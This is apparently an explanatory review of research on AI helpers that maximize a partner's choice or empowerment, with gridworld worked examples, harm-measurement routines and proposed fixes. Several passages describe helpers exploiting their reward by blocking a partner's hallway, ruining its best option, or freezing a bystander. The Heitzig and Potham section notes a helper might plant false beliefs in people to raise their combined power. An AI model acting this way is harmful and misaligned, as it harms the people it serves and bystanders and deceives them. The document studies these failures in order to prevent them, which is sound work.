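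The calculation simplifies the partner's behavior. The real helpers estimated choice from the partner's actions, so a partner that kept pushing against the helper in the same direction would have a measured choice close to zero. Blocking is rewarded only if the shut-out partner moves around a little.

### Why a longer horizon removes the incentive

Looking further ahead changes the sum, because the hallway then counts as part of what the partner can reach from the room. Take a room of three by three cells, with a hallway of three more cells leading off the middle of one side and the apple in the last of them. The partner stands in the room next to the hallway. If the helper steps into the first hallway cell and stays there, the partner waits where it is. If the helper keeps clear, the partner walks to the apple and stays. The table gives the helper's discounted total when it counts the states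 that the partner could reach:

| Horizon | Discount factor | Helper blocks | Helper keeps clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

At a horizon of 12, the partner can reach all 12 cells from anywhere, including the dead end. If the helper blocks the hallway, the partner loses the three hallway cells and can reach only 9. At a horizon of 3, a partner at the dead end can reach only four cells, so the helper does better by keeping it in the room.

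The low discount factor discourages blocking for a less reassuring reason. Stepping into the entrance immediately takes one cell away from the partner, and the helper gives little weight to what it would gain later. Such a helper passes the Dead End test but fails to open the door on the other grid. A helper that stood still in a corner would also pass the Dead End test, so passing it means little unless the same settings also pass a test in which the partner needs help.

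### A check that later versions dropped

The first version of the paper, posted in July 2021, reported a third check on the grid, in which the helper had to step out of its partner's path and often failed. Franzmeyer and colleagues dropped this check from later versions, so the helper's record looks somewhat better in the current one.

Moving out of the partner's way is harder than staying out of it because the helper has to act. On Dead End, an idle helper does no harm, but a helper that starts in the partner's way blocks the partner if it stays idle.

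The reward can also favor blocking the partner. For example, the two might meet in a narrow hallway. The partner can reach two cells in one step while the helper stands in front of it, and three if the helper gets out of the way. If the partner gives up and walks back into the open room, it can reach five. A short-sighted helper may therefore earn more by waiting for the partner to turn around than by letting it through.

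Another likely cause is a lack of data. A helper that estimates its partner's choice by counting where the partner goes next has good estimates only for situations it has seen often. If it seldom steps aside during training, it may never learn that stepping aside widens the partner's range. A designer can check for this by counting how often each situation occurred in training, and can collect the missing data by starting some episodes with the helper already standing aside.

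### A partner that knows what it wants

The helper can do harm even without hallways or doors. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational partner has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. It takes the better action 73% of the time, so its immediate choice is 0.84 bits. If both actions were worth 0.5, it would pick evenly and its immediate choice would be 1 bit. A helper that maximizes immediate choice prefers the second situation, although the partner's expected reward is lower there (0.5 instead of 0.73).

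Two more cases make the problem clearer:

| Value of the two actions | Immediate choice | Partner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.84 bits | 0.73 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 bit | 1 |

A helper can raise its partner's immediate choice from 0.84 bits to 1 bit by making the worse action as good as the better one, or by ruining the better one. It earns the same reward either way, and ruining an action is often easier. In the foraging game, a helper could walk away from the apple its partner was heading for, so that no direction was better than another.

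This problem did not dominate the two larger games, probably because the threat to the partner there was having too few good actions. A partner cornered by pursuers has at most one way out, and protecting it gives it several that are about equally safe. The measure fails when good help would make one action much better than the rest, such as when someone finds the key the partner was looking for.

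The partner's own values would correct the mistake. For a Boltzmann-rational partner whose actions have values $Q(a)$, on the scale used in the table,

$$\ln \sum_a e^{Q(a)} = \sum_a \pi_P(a)\,Q(a) + H(\pi_P)$$

The first term on the right is the partner's expected reward, and the second is its immediate choice, measured with natural logarithms. Going down the table, the left side is 1.31, 1.19, 0.69 and 1.69, which puts the four situations in the right order. But the helper can't work out this number by watching, because the partner's behavior depends only on the differences between its values and is therefore identical in the last three rows. To tell those rows apart, the helper needs to know how much the partner values what it gets, which is most of the information the method was designed not to need.

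### Partners that choose badly

The first version of the paper states that the method works only if the partner is rational. Extra options never hurt a partner that always picks the best one, but they can leave a partner that makes mistakes worse off. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational partner has a single action, worth 1, and a helper adds ten more, each worth 0. The partner now picks the good action only 21% of the time, so its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.21. Its immediate choice rises from 0 to 3.36 bits, and the helper's reward rises with it.

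The correction from the previous example doesn't help here, because the left side of the equation also increases with variety, rising from 1 to 2.54. Someone has to decide whether the clutter has any value to this partner.

More seriously, some options are dangerous to the partner. Opening the gate at the top of the stairs increases the number of places a toddler can reach, so a helper that maximized that number would open it. To avoid this, the helper would need to know that toddlers can fall down stairs.

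*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids goal inference partly because people may act suboptimally, not know their goals, or change their preferences, which makes it hard to infer a reward function from their behavior. Maximizing such a person's choices prevents wrong guesses about their goals, but it leaves them to cope with extra options, which they may also use poorly.

### A routine for testing a helper

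In all these failures, the partner's measured choice goes up while its reward stays flat or falls. The helper can't detect this, but a designer with a simulated partner can, because the designer knows the partner's goal.

1. **Score the partner's reward.** Record it in every run, next to the partner's measured choice. If the two move in opposite directions during training, stop and watch some episodes.
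2. **Run the partner with no helper.** Use the same starting positions and the same partner. The harm in each test is the partner's reward alone minus its reward with the helper, and a positive figure means that the helper should have stayed at home.
3. **Put goals in confined spots.** Try dead ends, corners and the far side of narrow passages, where options and goals are most likely to conflict.
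4. **Sweep the horizon and the discount factor together.** Keep only the settings that pass both a test where the partner needs help and one where it needs to be left alone.

The no-helper run matters most on a grid like Dead End, where the partner always succeeds alone. A randomly moving helper is a more lenient baseline because it will sometimes wander into the hallway and keep the partner from reaching the apple. A trained helper that occasionally blocks the partner could look harmless in comparison. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses a similar subtraction to measure harm to third parties, but its baseline has a reference helper instead of no helper.

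The partner should follow the same policy in both runs, or the difference between them will mix the helper's effect with the partner's reaction to it. But a fixed policy leaves out how people react. A person whom the helper has blocked three times may stop trying to use the hallway, and later recordings would then show no conflict. A second round of tests, in which the partner keeps learning, would catch this.

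Random goals are a poor substitute for the third step. Suppose the layout has 100 cells, three of them in a hallway that the helper always blocks. There is a 54% chance that 20 randomly placed goals all miss the hallway. Even if the tests covered every cell equally, the partner would reach its goal 97% of the time, and a designer who looked only at the average might call that a success. It is better to report the result for each goal position and look at the worst ones.

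Ten identical runs at one setting are good evidence, but they don't rule out a rare failure. If a helper blocked its partner in one run out of four, ten clean runs would still happen about 6% of the time. Sixty clean runs would lower the highest plausible failure rate to about 5%, and they take little compute on a small grid.

A designer who picks the settings that pass is using the partner's goal to choose them, so the finished helper depends on the goal more than its reward function alone would imply. This is acceptable if the settings also work for goals and layouts that weren't used to choose them. The designer should therefore set some layouts aside, choose the horizon and discount factor without them, and report results only on the layouts set aside.

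Another useful test is to run the same layout with partners ranging from one that picks almost at random to one that nearly always takes its best action. If the helper's benefit shrinks or turns negative as the partner becomes more decisive, the problem is how choice is measured, and further training won't fix it.

### Longer horizons

Lengthening the horizon is the simplest fix, and it worked on Dead End without giving the helper any new information. With the higher discount factor, the longer horizon also taught the helper to open the door. This gives Franzmeyer and colleagues' method an advantage over Assistance via Empowerment, which blocked the corridor at every horizon above 2.

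The horizon needed to keep the helper from blocking its partner depends on the layout and the discount factor. On the 12-cell grid above, a horizon of 4 is enough with a discount factor of 0.7, since keeping clear earns 33.3 and blocking earns 30. With a discount factor of 0.95, keeping clear earns about 152 and blocking earns 180, so the helper blocks. A higher discount factor gives more weight to where the partner ends up, and a partner at the dead end can reach only seven cells in four steps, while a partner shut in the room can reach nine. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test discount factors above 0.7 on the grid. Many reinforcement learning projects use 0.95 or more, and a designer who does so here would need to repeat the sweep.

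Whether a helper blocks its partner also depends on how it measures choice. Over 12 steps, a partner that starts at the dead end and moves at random has an entropic choice of only 2.53 bits, because it is still in the hallway about 79% of the time. Shut in the room, it would have about 3.2 bits. A helper that used entropy and assumed random movement would therefore keep blocking at a horizon where a helper that counts states would stop. This doesn't conflict with the experiment, because the researchers' helpers watched a partner with habits of its own, but their horizon of 12 isn't a safe default for other grids.

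Forecasts further ahead also combine more one-step estimates, each with its own error. One alternative to choosing a single horizon is to sample a later state at a random distance, so that near and far consequences both count. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does this, and criticizes earlier empowerment methods for looking only one time step ahead. With its standard discount factor of 0.9, the distance averages about ten steps.

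Looking further ahead doesn't help the helper when the partner's goal can't be undone. If the hallway in the 12-cell grid slopes so that the partner can't climb back, the partner's count at the bottom is 1, whatever the horizon. With a horizon of 12 and a discount factor of 0.7, the helper earns 16.2 for letting the partner go and 30 for blocking it. A helper would face the same problem with the family that decides to have a child.

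### Constraining the helper

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest a constrained objective, in which the helper maximizes choice only within limits that the designer sets. One form that such an objective could take is

$$\max_{\pi_H}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_H^{\,t}\, C_P(s_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_H^{\,t}\, L_P(s_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $L_P(s_t)$ is the number of states that the partner could reach if the helper were absent but can't reach with the helper where it is. The designer chooses *d*, the total loss to tolerate.

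On the 12-cell grid with a horizon of 1, a helper in the entrance takes away one cell at every step. With a discount factor of 0.7, the losses add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.33, so any limit below that rules out permanent blocking. A common way to train under such a limit is to penalize each lost cell and raise the penalty until the helper stays within the limit. Here a penalty of 0.75 per lost cell is just enough, because blocking earns 2.48 more than keeping clear before the penalty, and the penalty totals 2.50.

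A helper that only maximizes its partner's choices will take away one cell the partner was about to enter in order to open two that the partner will never use. The constraint limits how much the helper may take away, whatever it gives in return. It also works at a short horizon, where the objective alone fails, and on the sloping hallway, where no horizon is long enough for the objective alone to work. In both cases, stepping into the entrance leaves the helper worse off under the constraint.

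But the limit can't be zero, because every helper takes up some space, and one that may never remove a state from its partner's range could hardly come near the partner. A generous limit lets the helper block its partner for a while. With *d* set to 1 in the example, the helper could stand in the entrance for one step but not two. That is harmless to a patient partner, though it might harm one running from something.

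The constraint also rules out some good deeds. It would stop a helper from closing the gate at the top of the stairs, because that removes options from a toddler. With the two doors, where opening one closes the other, a strict limit would make the helper leave both alone even if it had good reason to think the partner wanted the closed one.

Finally, the designer has to know what the partner could reach without the helper. On a grid, the designer can find this by removing the helper and recounting the positions the partner can reach. Elsewhere, the helper needs a model of the environment or recordings of the partner acting alone, and errors in either will carry over into its estimate.

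### Adding some information about goals

A helper can know what its partner might want without knowing what it wants now. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to give some states more weight in the count. On the 12-cell grid with a horizon of 1, suppose the designer expects partners to want whatever is at the end of the hallway and counts that cell as *w* ordinary cells. Keeping the hallway clear then scores higher than blocking it once *w* is above about 2.5. This rough hint is enough to reverse the helper's behavior without specifying the partner's reward. A hint about the wrong cell would not help this partner, and a large weight on that cell could lead the helper to block the way to other places.

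Another approach changes what the helper measures. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) both define a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. Both avoid learning the person's actual goal, on the grounds that goals change, behavior doesn't identify them, and any prediction of them is uncertain. According to the 2026 paper, the AI system needs a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, and an understanding of how the environment responds to actions.

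This measure handles a partner that has already decided where to go. It treats each of the 12 cells as a possible goal and counts how many a partner would reach if it wanted to. With the hallway clear, the count is 12. With the helper in the entrance, only the nine cells in the room count. These figures are the same whether the real partner dithers or walks straight to its apple, because the calculation doesn't use its current habits. The score would fall if the helper ruined the partner's best option.

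The model of behavior can also include the partner's weaknesses. If people with a certain goal tend to get lost when there are too many doors, a helper will get less credit for extra doors under a model that represents this. The 2026 paper also says that its measure can include what people know about the AI system's actions and what they expect from others. Under such a measure, a helper could get little credit for holding a door open all day if its partner didn't know it would.

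The drawback is that someone has to supply the list of goals and the model of behavior. An error in the list does less damage here than it does to a goal-inferring helper, which has to settle on one candidate and fails if the true goal is missing. Here, a missing goal gets no deliberate support, but the partner may still reach it with help intended for nearby goals. An error in the model could do more damage. If the model assumes that people always find the shortest route, the helper will consider a maze as good as an open field.

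Irreversible goals remain difficult. At the bottom of the sloping hallway, a partner can attain only one of the 12 goals, so a helper that adds up power over time would still prefer to keep it in the room. To let the partner go, the helper needs either a constraint or some evidence about what this partner wants. Slight evidence could be enough. For example, if a partner has walked up to the same blocked entrance five times, the helper could treat the repeated attempts as a reason to move.

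## Protecting other agents in the same space

When a helper moves a box out of its partner's way, the box may end up in someone else's way. A helper whose reward measures only its partner's options is not penalized for this. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues at the University of Washington, studies this side effect on small simulated grids. Similarly, a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager could leave the rest of the team with nowhere to meet.

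The paper appeared in November 2025, and the researchers later rewrote much of it. The earlier version relied on hand-designed layouts with a narrow hallway and left the general conditions for harm to future work. The current version adds a theorem about those conditions and tests of helpers on randomly generated layouts.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's empowerment (how much its own actions determine where it ends up) under two helpers. One is the trained helper, with policy $\pi_H$. The other is a reference helper, with policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which here acts at random. The partner and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases. The bystander's total empowerment under a helper with policy $\pi$ is

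$$J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, E_B(s_t)\right]$$

where $E_B(s_t)$ is its empowerment at step *t* and γ is the discount factor. Disempowerment is the difference between the two totals:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_H)$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained helper disempowers the bystander.

For example, a bystander that picks evenly among its five actions in a hallway has a one-step empowerment of 1.37 bits, and a box on one side lowers this to 0.72. If the bystander stands there for a 50-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, the box reduces its total discounted empowerment by about 26 bits.

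A random helper is as lenient a baseline here as it is when testing for harm to the partner. If a bystander has 1 bit when alone, 0.8 bits with a random helper and 0.9 bits with the trained one, $D_B$ is negative even though the bystander would be better off alone.

### When trade-offs add up to a loss

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the partner's total future empowerment and lower the bystander's, both compared with the reference helper. Three quantities matter:

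- The excess, η, is how much more often the trained helper takes trade-off actions than the reference helper does, added up over the episode with discounting. If the trained helper takes them 30% of the time and the random one 10%, the excess over ten steps is about 2.
- The loss, δ, is the least that any of these actions costs the bystander.
- The offset, ε, is the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained helper does.

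If ηδ is greater than ε, the trained helper disempowers the bystander. For example, if the excess η is 2, each unit of excess causes a loss δ of 0.3 bits, and the offset is at most ε = 0.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 bits.

The theorem assumes that any benefits offsetting the bystander's losses are small, which already assumes much of the conclusion. A helper that clears a path for its partner often clears it for the bystander too, and the definition of a trade-off action doesn't limit how large such benefits can be. To check the assumption for a trained helper, a researcher would have to measure all of the bystander's gains, and could then compute the net loss directly without the theorem.

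The losses can also overlap. Each one covers the bystander's whole future, so if a helper takes several steps to push a box into a hallway, the blockage counts against each step. Suppose the bystander loses 0.3 bits once from the blockage, but the trade-off actions leading up to it have an excess of 2. The formula then gives a loss of 0.6 bits. With gains of 0.5 bits elsewhere, the bystander would be ahead by 0.2 bits, but the formula would put it behind by 0.1. For the theorem to hold, the offset must also cover this double counting.

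The theorem is more useful as a description of how harm arises. Neither the definition of a trade-off action nor the condition involves anyone's goals, so the partner and the bystander needn't be competing. The helper only has to prefer actions that happen to harm the bystander.

### Disempower-Grid

The researchers built a set of environments called Disempower-Grid to measure how often this happens. Each is a 5 by 5 grid with walls, boxes, a partner, a bystander and a helper. The partner and the bystander each earn 1 point for reaching their own goal, which then moves to another free cell. Neither gains when the other fails. Both use the A* algorithm to find a shortest route, and neither can walk through a box.

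The helper comes in four kinds. One walks around the grid and pushes boxes next to it, and another can also pull them. A third has no body and can move any box on the grid by one cell, and the fourth can also freeze the bystander for a few steps. Training a helper takes about three minutes on one graphics card, which makes it practical to use 100 layouts for each kind.

To estimate an agent's empowerment, the program simulates many three-step futures. In each one, the agent starts with a particular action, and then everyone moves at random. The estimate measures how much the first action reveals about the cell where the agent ends up. It would be about 0.71 bits in the middle of a large open grid, and it is 0 for an agent with boxes or walls on all four sides.

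This estimate departs from the definition, which uses the agents' actual policies and would give almost no empowerment to agents this predictable. Random movement avoids that problem, but the simulated helper also moves at random, so the estimate reflects where the helper has put the boxes but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

Yang and colleagues trained some helpers to maximize the partner's empowerment and others to maximize the chance that the partner reaches its goal. They call the second kind "goal inference", but these helpers can see the goal and don't have to infer anything. The table gives the share of layouts in which each helper disempowered the bystander:

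| What the helper can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on the partner's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The gaps in the first two rows could therefore be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large to be. Knowing the partner's goal did not protect the bystander in any condition, and in two of them it made harm much more common.

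Extra abilities did not always increase the harm to the bystander. Helpers trained on empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when they could move any box than when they had to push and pull. This makes sense because a helper that can move any box has no body to block a hallway, and it can move the one box that traps its partner without disturbing the rest.

These percentages depend heavily on how the program generates layouts. It starts the partner in a cell with few free neighbors and puts boxes next to it, then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The partner therefore has a lot to gain from the helper, while the bystander already has a clear route and mostly stands to lose. The small grid also leaves few places to put a box out of everyone's way. If the bystander started out trapped too, a helper that cleared boxes might often free both. The rates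 show that harm is common when one agent needs rescuing and the other doesn't, but they don't measure how often a household robot would get in someone's way.

### Why freezing separates the two helpers

A frozen bystander can't act, so its measured empowerment is zero until it thaws. In the earlier version of the experiment, a freeze lasted four steps, so a helper could keep the bystander frozen permanently by using one action in four to refreeze it. The reward includes no penalty for doing so.

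The gap between 27% and 96% probably comes from how much each helper gains by freezing the bystander. A helper that wants its partner to reach a particular cell benefits if the bystander can't step into the path. Once the boxes are out of the way, it may have no better use for its actions, so even a small benefit makes freezing worthwhile. A helper trained on empowerment gains much less. Its reward depends on the cells within three steps of the partner, so a distant bystander doesn't affect it, and a nearby one still takes up a cell when frozen. The estimate also assumes random movement, so stopping a bystander that was about to cross the partner's route adds little to the reward.

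A helper trained on empowerment can still learn to freeze the bystander. In the earlier version, a helper rewarded only for the partner's empowerment did so on a hand-designed layout, and it froze the bystander more often as training went on. The lower rate in the current version may therefore be due to layouts where the bystander rarely affects the partner, and a grid with more hallways could narrow the gap between the two helpers' freezing rates.

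### Four ways to do harm

The earlier version showed one example layout for each kind of helper, and the harm came about differently in each:

- **Leaving a box in the way.** A helper that could push and pull moved a box into the hallway that the bystander needed. It would have helped its partner just as much by stepping aside. It could have pulled the box back, but it never did, because its reward gave it no reason to.
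- **Making a change it couldn't undo.** A helper that could only push gave its partner less help than the pulling helper, yet it cost the bystander about as much. Limiting what a helper can do therefore doesn't necessarily limit the harm it does.
- **Rearranging boxes from a distance.** A helper without a body couldn't block anyone itself, but the boxes it moved could.
- **Disabling the bystander directly.** The helper that could freeze the bystander did so, and the partner's empowerment rose along with its use of the freeze.

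The researchers then varied the first of these layouts by moving the goals and a key that an agent had to pick up before its goal counted. A helper trained on the partner's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 variations. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the helper couldn't push the box there. The bystander was harmed about as often when it and the partner had different goals, which suggests the harm came from the shape of the space and not from a conflict between them.

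None of the helpers in the current version's table maximized choice, so those rates don't apply directly to the helper of Franzmeyer and colleagues. The earlier version is more relevant because it reports significant harm under all four goal-agnostic objectives tested on the hand-designed layouts, and its conclusion refers to helpers that maximize "the empowerment or choice" of a person.

A choice-maximizing helper could treat a bystander better or worse depending on how the designer describes the state. If the state includes only the partner's position, the bystander's movements don't count, and the helper has no more reason to protect the bystander than a helper trained on empowerment does. If the state includes everyone's position, the bystander's movements add to the partner's measured choice, so freezing the bystander would lower the helper's reward. This protection would come from a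 flaw in the measure, so fixing the flaw would remove it. Nobody appears to have compared the two versions.

Evidence from people using AI systems is also missing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses real conversations to study how a chatbot can disempower its own user, in a broader sense of the word, and leaves harm to other people for future work. It found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. If users approve of responses that may weaken their own position, their ratings are unlikely to reveal harm to a bystander, who gives no rating.

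### Rewarding the helper for both

The simplest remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the helper's reward, so that the helper maximizes

$$J_P(\pi_H) + J_B(\pi_H)$$

where $J_P$ is the partner's total, defined in the same way as the bystander's. This borrows from the social empowerment that van der Heiden and colleagues used to coordinate teammates. Yang and colleagues tested it on the 106 layouts where a helper trained only on the partner's empowerment had done harm. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest.

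An appendix to the earlier version counts 51 layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose and 55 where it did not, or 48% and 52%, so the reported percentages may be swapped. Either way, the joint objective helped the bystander in about half of the layouts. In the other half, the bystander's empowerment ended 0.59% lower than with a random helper, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

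Across all 106 layouts, protecting the bystander significantly lowered the partner's reward compared with the helper that served only the partner, while the bystander's reward rose. On the one layout that the researchers show in detail, both agents still did better than with a random helper.

The two versions of the paper judge this tradeoff differently. The earlier version concludes that joint empowerment may not be an effective objective for an assistant, because an assistant's main job is to help its partner. The current version suggests that a helper that accepts the tradeoff may better fit the values of a wider society, but leaves the question open. Joint empowerment is also harder to use with many bystanders, because the helper has to know what actions each of them can take.

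### How to weight several people

A designer can give the bystander a weight λ, so that the helper maximizes $J_P + \lambda J_B$. The published results cover only weights of 0 and 1, and an intermediate weight might protect the bystander while reducing $J_P$ less. But a weighted sum ignores how evenly the benefit is shared. With equal weights, the helper would value giving two people 2 bits each the same as giving one of them 4 bits and the other none.

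Heitzig and Potham propose an alternative in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They start with each person's individual power $I_h$, which is 3 bits for someone who can reliably attain any of eight goals. They then combine these into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where ξ sets how strongly the objective resists inequality. Each extra bit that a person gains counts for less than the one before, so raising someone from 0 to 1 bit matters much more than raising someone from 5 to 6.

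The table applies both formulas, with ξ = 1, to a situation like the start of a Disempower-Grid layout, where the partner is stuck and the bystander is free. The numbers of bits are invented:

| Outcome | Partner | Bystander | Sum | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper does nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Partner free, bystander trapped | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.17 |
| Partner free, bystander hemmed in | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
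| Both moderately free | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Both free | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Unlike the sum, *P* is higher when both people are moderately free than when one is free and the other is restricted. But under either formula, the helper gains by freeing its partner and restricting the bystander, because the partner starts with the least power. A formula that favors equality protects whoever is worst off, so a bystander who starts with more power may still lose a lot of it.

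Heitzig and Potham give the strongest protection to a person's last bit of power, the difference between having two attainable goals and having one. If *k* is at most $2^{\xi}-1$, no increase in the power of *k* other people who start at 1 bit can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. This is because losing the last bit adds $1-2^{-\xi}$ to the sum inside the logarithm, and each of the others can remove at most $2^{-\xi}$ from it. With ξ = 1, one person's gains can't justify taking another's last bit, but two people's gains can. With ξ = 3, it would take eight people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

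One starting assumption is that the objective treats everyone alike, so the helper's owner gets no extra weight. That is reasonable for a public service but not for a personal assistant, which would work as hard for strangers as for its owner. A designer could give the owner more weight, but would have to drop this assumption and decide how much more to give.

Heitzig and Potham also work out that a helper with this objective would generally split resources equally between two people, unless the resources are worth far more undivided. They expect it to avoid giving one person the means to harm another. But they also list undesirable possibilities, including that the helper might give people false beliefs about each other to raise their combined power, for example when distrust keeps them from cooperating. To discourage this, they suggest penalizing the helper for the gap between what people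 believe about others' behavior and its own model of that behavior.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but its 2025 predecessor, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, includes a learning experiment on a grid. Both papers warn that such a helper might move power from one person to another. Neither treats this as clearly undesirable, since the helper would do this only when the combined measure rises.

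### Preserving what others can do later

An older line of work starts with an agent that has its own task and adds consideration for whoever comes next. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a bonus when it finishes. The bonus reflects how much reward others can expect from the state it leaves behind:

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

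Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, $s'$ is the final state, and each *V* is a possible forecast of someone's future reward, with probability *P(V)*. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others.

In a grid experiment, an agent needed wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory to make a box. When it ignored others, it left with the key. When it gave others a small weight, it returned the key on its way out. When it gave them a larger weight, it also carried extra materials to the factory for the next agent, although the next agent could have fetched them with no more effort.

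When two agents worked at the same time, the rewards were as follows:

| Weight on the other agent | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90 points, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight on the other agent exceeds 1/90. Above a weight of 1, the considerate agent lets the other agent use the key first, losing 8 points while the other agent gains 8. The total doesn't improve, so a very small weight brings nearly all the benefit. That is encouraging for the partner in Disempower-Grid, because a helper might protect a bystander while giving up little whenever the harm comes from carelessness, as with the box that it could have left alone.

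Giving one bystander a large weight can hurt others. In another example, one agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through its garden. A considerate agent that gave the garden's owner a weight of 1 took a longer path around the garden. With a weight of 10, the considerate agent spent 50 points on a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

Alamdari and colleagues also developed a version closer to maximizing choice, which rewards the agent for the share of future tasks that others can still start. In their example, five other agents needed a key to collect packages, and they had access to different rooms. The considerate agent left the key in a nearby room open to two of them when the weight on this reward was 1, in a room open to four when it was 5, and in a distant common area open to all when it was 25. At a weight of 5, letting two more agents reach the key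 is worth 2 points, or two extra steps of walking.

This method needs forecasts of what others will want to do, and the researchers don't say where realistic forecasts would come from. Rewards also come in different units for different agents, so weighting agents equally may not give them equal consideration. An agent that expects a penalty when it finishes its task may avoid finishing. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) presents results from this work as a step toward AI agents that serve people with different interests, but it does not solve these problems.

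For a personal helper, the most useful idea in *Be Considerate* may be a variant that counts harm to others but not benefits. It replaces each forecast $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off and gains nothing for leaving them better off. Applied to a helper with a partner and a bystander, and using empowerment relative to the reference helper, this becomes

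$$J_P(\pi_H) - \lambda \max\left(0,\; D_B\right)$$

The joint objective rewards the helper for neglecting its partner whenever it can do more for the bystander. Suppose it can give both of them 3 bits, or its partner 2 and the bystander 5. The joint objective favors the second outcome, with 7 bits against 6. If the bystander would have had 3 bits with the reference helper, the harm-only objective favors the first, because it gives no credit for the bystander's extra bits. The harm-only objective should therefore reduce the loss to the partner that Yang and colleagues measured, but nobody appears to have trained a helper with it on Disempower-Grid.

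The harm-only version still allows harm if the partner gains enough. In the table of invented outcomes, with λ = 1, freeing the partner while hemming in the bystander is worth 3 − 2 = 1, which is better than doing nothing. With λ = 2 it is worth −1, so the helper would leave its partner stuck unless it could find another way. Because $D_B$ is a total, a helper could also block the bystander temporarily and make up for it later. A limit on the loss at each step would prevent this, but it would also rule out briefly blocking a hallway to carry a box through.
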